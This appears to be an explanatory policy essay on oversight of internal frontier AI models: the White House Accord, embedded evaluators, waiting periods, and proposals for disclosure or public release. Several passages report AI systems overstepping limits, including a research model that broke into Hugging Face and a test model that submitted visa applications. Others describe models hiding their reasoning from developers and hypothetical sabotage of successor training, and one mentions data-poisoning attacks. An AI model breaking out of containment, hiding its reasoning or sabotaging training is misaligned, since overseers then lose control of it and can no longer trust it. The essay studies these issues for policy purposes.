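On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). The one-page Accord asks for four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and independent supervision by the company's board (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Its commitments are legally voluntary (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called the Accord "morally binding".

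The Accord set no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, whose statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the timetable:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls.
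- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review whether it is keeping to the Accord.

The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The break-in at Hugging Face fits that description of unexpected access quite well, and the published wording does not limit the commitment to released models. On this point, the Accord could do more about internal models than the June order does.

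Each company hires its own auditor, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the December commitments requires them to publish their findings. The timetable does not specify whether an auditor must see the company's strongest internal model. An auditor could apparently satisfy the timetable by spending a week reading policies rather than a year testing models. Safe Superintelligence is not a signatory.

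In October the task force also warned companies that it would not tolerate delays in telling the government about accidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, one of the task force's leaders, is to build a system for companies to report hacks, breaches and other problems. The task force's first case involved a test model at Anthropic that had submitted visa applications, so it is already looking at behaviour before release. Companies' reports will go to the government, and it is unclear how much the public will learn from them.

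Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The Accord's first test will be whether all six companies have hired an auditor by the end of December, and whom they choose.

### Independence, staff and secrecy

Gyges (2026) makes the sharpest attack on embedded evaluators in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, it is too small, and Anthropic could take away any power it has.

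METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It refuses money from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a lot, as it was in the Hugging Face investigation.

Gyges also traces some of METR's money back to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic and whose former chief executive now works there. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR grew, and later a RAND programme that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects the grant to the RAND programme was always meant for METR but admits there is no proof.

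Ties like these would probably disqualify an accountant from auditing a public company, but they have not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. In May, METR publicly rejected the reasoning behind one of the company's main risk conclusions, and in November it argued that the company's July models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. METR's decisions about what to leave out are harder to judge, but its account of the Frontier Risk Report shows that relationships with companies influenced them, at least in small ways.

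Independence may be an even bigger problem for some other evaluators. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture helps other businesses adopt Claude, so an unfavourable report could hurt its own sales.

METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, and placing six people in each of the six companies that signed the Accord would take 36. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, so it can afford to grow. But people who can assess a frontier model are scarce, and the companies want to hire them too. Six evaluators can't follow everything that thousands of employees do. Like the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, they will probably need AI, including AI made by the company they are assessing, to read most of the records.

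Bank supervisors have authority that METR would lack even with more money. A bank cannot make them leave, and their agencies can fine it or order it to change its practices. METR can publish a report, but Anthropic could end the arrangement if it disliked the report. Doing so soon after such a public promise would be embarrassing, and outsiders would learn something from the decision.

Evaluators also have to keep secrets, because details of a model's training could help competitors and details of its hacking abilities could help criminals. Every evaluator who holds such information is another target for thieves. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later searched its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. As companies hire more auditors, more organisations will hold sensitive information, and some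 will have weaker security than the AI companies.

### When officials know and the public does not

There is a reasonable case that informing officials is enough. If an internal model finds unpatched flaws in software, a government can warn the software's owners. Voters can do little with a list of the flaws, and publishing it would help attackers. Bank supervisors also keep their findings confidential, partly because news of a weak bank could start a run on it, and few people think this means banks have no oversight.

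But bank supervision also shows how confidential oversight can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's review found that supervisors had identified serious problems but had not done enough to make the bank fix them. Customers could not ask why the problems remained because they did not know about the warnings. AI officials have less legal power and experience than those bank supervisors had.

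What officials learn also depends on what they test for. The classified tests under the June order measure hacking ability, which matters to agencies that protect computer networks. A model could get unremarkable scores on these tests and still be hiding its reasoning from its developers or doing much of the work of building its successor. METR studies these risks more closely than the order requires officials to.

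Officials also have their own interests. The government wants to use the strongest models for defence and intelligence, and it wants American companies to stay ahead of China. An agency that relies on a model may be reluctant to stop its developer from building a better one. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the White House knows about a secret project and protects it, which could happen without corruption if officials thought secrecy served the country.

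Officials who know about a model provide oversight only if they can act on what they learn and outsiders can find out whether they did. The public could learn that a model exists, who tested it and for how long, what the testers concluded, and what the government did, without seeing details that would help a hacker. METR's reports on Anthropic already come close to this, but they don't cover what the government did.

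At present, the outsiders who know about internal models are mostly not the ones who can restrict them. METR sees internal models and publishes its conclusions, but cannot stop a company from using them. The US government has shown that it can force a company to withdraw a model, but its testing scheme starts only when a company plans a release, and it will not explain how the scheme works. METR might notice if Anthropic used an internal-only model to build its next one, but at most other companies, it is not clear that anyone outside would.

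## Proposals to disclose or release models before they build their successors

Outsiders mostly learn about an internal model through an accident, a leak or the company's own announcement. Several proposals would instead set rules for disclosure or release. The mildest asks companies to explain in advance how they handle risk. The most demanding would stop a company from using a model to build its successor until the public had used that model for 90 days.

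### Explaining risks before release

METR's proposal, in its January 2025 essay, was the least demanding. METR wanted companies to test a model for dangerous abilities before staff use it widely, and to avoid building models that their safeguards cannot handle. Companies would also publish their policies on when to train a more powerful model, how to disclose dangerous abilities, and how to limit the risks of internal use. METR called for much stronger whistleblower protections so that the public could have some confidence that companies followed these policies.

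The essay compares powerful AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where researchers have to take strong security measures long before anyone has a product. Thieves can copy a model that nobody is using, so switching it off does not remove the risk. People also need time to prepare. They are harder to fool with fake photographs if they know that a program can make a realistic photograph of any scene.

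METR's proposal would let companies delay disclosure, which it compared to the way security researchers can wait before publishing a software flaw. This makes the proposal easier for companies to accept, but its main weakness is that a company can keep deciding it is too early to disclose a model until the model is obsolete. California now requires some of what METR wanted, but the frameworks that companies publish there reveal little about what any particular model can do.

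### Scores, safety cases and ten thousand researchers

Kokotajlo's 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project goes much further. He wants chief executives to promise publicly that they will not train AGI in secret, even if they could. Voluntary commitments and government rules would then make the promise hard to break unnoticed:

- Once its models reach agreed scores on certain benchmarks, a company posts its best internal results on every important measure of ability.
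- It publishes a safety case, a document explaining why it believes it is not endangering the public, and keeps it up to date. Anyone can comment, and employees can criticise it online without getting their posts approved.
- It gives at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it still uses internally, so that they can look for weaknesses and study alignment.

The scores would let the public follow the capability gap directly. Outsiders know how far Anthropic's Model 4 was ahead of its public models only because the company gave METR access to some of its data. Under Kokotajlo's rule, every leading company would publish that comparison. But many existing tests are now too easy for the best models, and a company that helps decide which measures count as important could leave out the most worrying one.

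Kokotajlo expects the whole package to put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking safety cases and studying the models. METR has six people inside Anthropic, so 10,000 researchers would be a huge increase, though each would have much less access to the company.

The strongest objection to the third measure is that 10,000 people are hard to vet. They would use the model on the company's computers and could not copy it, but some might misuse it or let somebody steal their password. Suppose this happens to one researcher in 3,000 each year. The chance of at least one case in a year is then

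**1 − (1 − 1/3,000)^10,000 ≈ 96%**

Monitoring could catch many of these cases before they did harm. Companies already accept similar risks when it suits them. For example, Anthropic collected human feedback with its biological-weapons filters off, on platforms that about 50,000 people could access. Kokotajlo admits that bad actors would learn some things sooner under his plan, but he expects company leaders and the White House to exaggerate this harm.

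*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a narrower disclosure. Companies would regularly report how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. In the paper's example, a company spends 64% on making its models more capable, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research, including safety. The public would learn how much effort goes into the next model, but not how good that model is. The figures would be of little use to a thief or a competitor.

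Larsen and Dean see the reports as a first step towards capping the share of computing power used for capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

### Amodei's waiting period

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh's (2026) newsletter summary in *AI*.

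1. **Risk assessments.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models. The government can block internal training and use as well as releases.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company admits them.
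4. **A speed limit.** A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency can make the wait much longer.
5. **Pacing.** A company cannot train or deploy a model above certain levels of ability unless its safety and security have improved to match.

Such a law would cover internal models far more clearly than current laws do. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas. A company that obeyed the law could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness, which Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

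In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) backs the first three principles on behalf of the AI Futures Project. He agrees that the government should be able to block a model, but expects bitter arguments over individual decisions because nobody can yet measure these risks well.

The speed limit is the newest idea that a company leader has endorsed. Amodei treats AI's role in research as a spectrum, from making calculations on chips more efficient, which AI has done for years, to building its own successor without any human understanding how. He uses the waiting period to draw a line between these extremes.

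The public would learn nothing from the wait alone, because a company could wait 90 days with a model that outsiders had never heard of and then use it to develop its successor. The wait would give evaluators and officials time to examine a model before it influenced the next one.

Anthropic has started a shorter version, which Amodei calls an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, staff will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh notes that they can still use it for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) presents the difference between 14 and 60 days as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors.

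Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, mainly to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse.

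The pause on releases may matter more to the public than the two-week wait. After the wait, Anthropic can use a new model to develop its successor, while customers have no date for getting either model. The capability gap would then grow for as long as the pause lasted. Amodei announced both the pause and the wait publicly, so people know the gap may be growing, but they have no regular figures on how fast.

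### How much time a wait buys

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of a waiting period. Gould and Bostock used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) to estimate the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI).

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
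|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days, or 60–90 days in Lifland's estimates | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

Lifland's figures are medians of very wide ranges. The two analyses also share a model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The delays are short because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A simple formula shows when this stops being true. Suppose that the help AI gives researchers doubles every *d* days, and that a company has to use models that are *w* days old. It then gets this fraction of the help it could have had:

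**2^(−*w*/*d*)**

If the help doubles every 180 days, a 60-day wait leaves the company with 79% of it and a 14-day wait with 95%. If it doubles every 30 days, the figures fall to 25% and 72%. A company therefore loses little by waiting at first, but much more during the very fast progress that *AI 2027* describes. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a forum post by elifland and romeo (2026), makes a similar point and recommends combining a wait with a cap on computing power, because the cap would slow research immediately.

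Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. None of the waits in the table provides that much time. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He optimistically assumes that a runaway process would take six more generations of Claude, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little does not help and the driver has to stop.

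The pretraining delay achieves even less by this measure. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since Anthropic may lose some of its competitive position while the rest of its research, and everyone else's, continues.

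The estimates for the 60-to-90-day wait are generous in one respect, because Lifland assumed the wait would cover every small improvement from January 2027. Amodei's wording covers only a model with "significantly greater capabilities". A company that improved its model slightly every week could argue that no single version qualified.

A California bill introduced in December would combine a waiting period with disclosure. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers spend on frontier research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. The bill does not yet specify the cap or the length of the wait. Developers would also have to publish reports on their models' abilities, their use of computing power, and how much their staff think AI speeds up their work. These reports would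 be similar to Kokotajlo's public scores.

The bill's exemption for models trained with less than 10²⁵ calculations is a serious loophole. Lifland and colleagues think a new model below that limit can probably already beat the older, larger models that would be allowed after a wait of several months. Independent checks on the published reports would not begin until October 2028. The AI Futures Project advised one of the bill's sponsors and wants it to pass, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate these faults.

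### Public use first

Patel would add one condition to Amodei's waiting period, that a company could not use a model to build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. Eight days earlier, Brinton had suggested a simpler version in *If it's not safe for the public*, which would let companies use only released models for their own research.

Patel's rule would reveal far more than any published score, because customers, reporters and independent researchers could try the model before it helped build the next one. Outsiders could also start putting pressure on the company earlier, since much of that pressure begins with a release. Patel hopes the rule would alert the public and governments, help companies find alignment problems, and prevent one company from gaining too much power.

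The rule would not force a company to release every model, or to release one before its safeguards were ready. Patel would also let the public version refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign competitors could not use it to speed up their own. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for research only if Fable was also available to the public.

Anthropic weakened Fable in the most dangerous areas, so people who tried it would learn least about those areas. To close this gap in the rule, a law would need to limit how much weaker the public version could be.

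The rule could also set companies back a long way. A company would have to wait for as long as it takes to prepare a release, plus 90 days. Preparation took just under four months for Mythos Preview and Fable, which would make the total about seven months. At METR's latest estimated pace, a model that old can handle tasks only about a quarter as long as the newest one can. Brinton's version would set companies back less. He calculates that Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on the AECI index from late February to late September, which is about nine weeks of progress at the recent rate.

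A company under Patel's rule would want to release its models sooner. Skipping training in slide design would be a good way to save time, but the company might also rush its safeguards, since each day spent improving a filter would delay its research by a day. The rule would therefore probably need an outside body to decide when the safeguards were good enough, and Lifland expects such judgements to be contested.

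### Whether "too dangerous to release" means "too dangerous to use"

The obvious objection to Patel is that some models are too dangerous to release at all. He replies that such a model is even less suitable for building its successor, and compares the company to someone who thinks a dog is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with a baby. His argument has four premises:

1. If a company calls a model too dangerous to release, it does not trust the model's alignment or its own ability to monitor the model.
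2. Building a successor gives a model at least as many chances to do harm as serving the public does, and the harm could be worse.
3. A model therefore needs alignment and monitoring at least as good for that work as for public use.
4. A company should not give a model work for which its alignment and monitoring are too weak.

It follows that a company should not use a model to build its successor if it considers the model too dangerous to release.

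The second premise is plausible, because a model that helps train the next one could tamper with its training data or leave weaknesses in the systems meant to contain it. But the first premise is wrong, because a company may distrust its customers more than its model.

A model might never deceive its developer or work against it, yet a clever user could sometimes trick it into giving real help with a weapon. If one person in a million would try this, the developer should expect 100 such people among 100 million users and 0.003 among 3,000 employees. Release would make this danger about 33,000 times greater, while the danger that the model will sabotage its successor would stay close to zero. The developer could reasonably withhold the model from the public and still use it for research.

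Some real cases are like this. Scientific American reported that Anthropic declined to release Mythos Preview because the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's current pause is meant to last until the company can detect misuse better. Patel's argument does work for the research model that broke into Hugging Face. Nobody needed to trick that model, and a company that could not contain it during a test had no good reason to trust it to build a successor.

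The employees who spoke to Mills in November mostly described the second problem, models that were hard to control and hid their reasoning. Some of them favoured keeping future models for internal use. If the employees are right, this would protect the public from misuse but leave the more serious danger in place.

Patel partly answers the misuse case. He argues that monitors too weak to catch a model helping to make a biological weapon cannot be trusted to catch a group of rogue agents in a data centre. His argument has some merit, since agents can also influence each other, as they did on OpenAI's message board. But recognising a disguised question about biology is a different task from finding sabotage in a million lines of code, and a company could be good at finding sabotage but bad at recognising such questions. Patel therefore goes too far when he treats the problems of public release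 as a subset of the problems of building a successor.

A successful release would not prove that a model was safe for research either. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, found most of the essay very convincing but doubted this part. If a model completes *n* independent tasks without once sabotaging any, there is a standard 95% upper limit on how often it does so:

**rate ≤ 3/*n***

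With ten million tasks a day for 90 days, the limit is about one in 300 million, but it applies only to tasks like the ones customers set. None of those tasks would have given the model access to its successor's training, and a model waiting for that access would behave well until it had it.

The public might also be testing a safer version of the model than the one staff use. In Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*, the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that companies have often not put safeguards on their internal models. Ninety days without incident under filters and monitoring would be little evidence of how the same model behaves without them.

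A narrower rule would avoid the misuse objection. A company that withheld a model would have to tell an outside evaluator why. If the company was worried about controlling the model, it could not use it to build a successor. If it was worried only about misuse, it could do so once the evaluator had confirmed that the model was well aligned and that the company's monitoring worked. But the public would be unable to try the model and would again depend on an evaluator.

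### What secrecy protects

Delaney and Acharya, in their 2025 commentary for AI Frontiers, argue that hidden models need better protection first. A foreign government that steals models only after their release will remain months behind, so to catch up it has to steal an internal one. RAND, a research institute, has defined five levels of security for AI companies, from stopping amateur hackers to stopping the most capable states. Google described Gemini 2.5 as meeting only the second level. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

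They also worry about sabotage. They cite an experiment in which researchers manipulated a model's output by adding as few as 100 doctored examples to its training data. If attackers corrupted an internal model in a similar way, and the company used it to train the next one, the fault could spread through every later generation.

Delaney and Acharya doubt that companies will solve this alone, because the highest level of security would be extremely expensive and would slow their research. They want the US government to help, and to require companies to tell it about their strongest internal systems, how staff use them and how well the companies protect them. They also think the gap could be useful, because security firms could use a new model to repair software before attackers get anything similar. Anthropic arranged roughly this with Mythos Preview the following spring. Patel's rule would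 still allow this, but the company could not use the model to build its successor in the meantime.

Putting protection first may take years. If the public had to wait until companies could keep the most capable states out of their systems, it might learn about the most important models only after they had been replaced. Telling officials sooner would help the government more than the public.

Openness could also make the race between companies more dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed this in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Suppose that the leading company is *m* months ahead, and that making its next system safe would take *s* months of extra work. It can do that work and stay in front only if

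***s* < *m***

A developer with a six-month lead can do four months of safety work and stay ahead. If openness helps its rivals cut the lead to three months, it can't. Bostrom thought openness about safety methods and goals was probably good in the short and long run. He was more worried about openness about source code, scientific results, and possibly capabilities.

Of Bostrom's worries, the one about capabilities applies to Kokotajlo's public scores. It is a weaker objection now than in 2017, because companies hire each other's staff and announce their most impressive results, so rivals already have a fair idea of what is possible. Kokotajlo once shared this worry but no longer does.

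Rivals gain more from access to a model than from knowing its score, because they can train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil or steal. By the same reasoning, releasing strong models sooner would help Chinese companies. A public version that refused to do AI research would reduce the problem, but competitors could still copy its other skills.

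In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the United States can tolerate some delay. It has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and this advantage will matter more as AI does more of the work. The advantage could shrink if export controls failed, or if China pooled its computing power and American companies did not. But if Parrack is broadly right, losing a few months of lead is a weaker reason for secrecy than it first appears.

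### Abilities, access and weights

The strength of these objections depends heavily on what a company shares. The company can describe a model's abilities, let people use the model on the company's computers, or publish the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

| | Disclosing abilities | Granting access | Publishing weights |
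|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Shows thieves which model is worth stealing | Gives thieves more accounts to attack | Leaves nothing to steal |
| Misuse | Little direct help | Possible, but the company can monitor and block users | Users can remove the safeguards |
| Help to rivals | Shows what is possible | Provides answers for distillation | Provides the whole model |
| Can the company undo it? | No, but the information soon becomes outdated | Yes, for future use | No |
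| Who proposes it | METR and Kokotajlo | Kokotajlo for researchers, Patel for the public | None of them |

The arguments for secrecy are strongest against publishing a model's weights, which none of the proposals discussed here includes. They are still serious against giving outsiders access to the model, especially if it is well aligned but easily misused. They are weak against publishing test scores, provided the company leaves out details such as how to exploit a particular flaw.

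Delaney and Acharya's demand that protection come first therefore makes the most sense for access to models. A company with poor security has good reason to keep 10,000 researchers away from its strongest model until it can monitor them properly. It could publish the model's scores in the meantime, since capable foreign spies probably already know roughly how good the model is.
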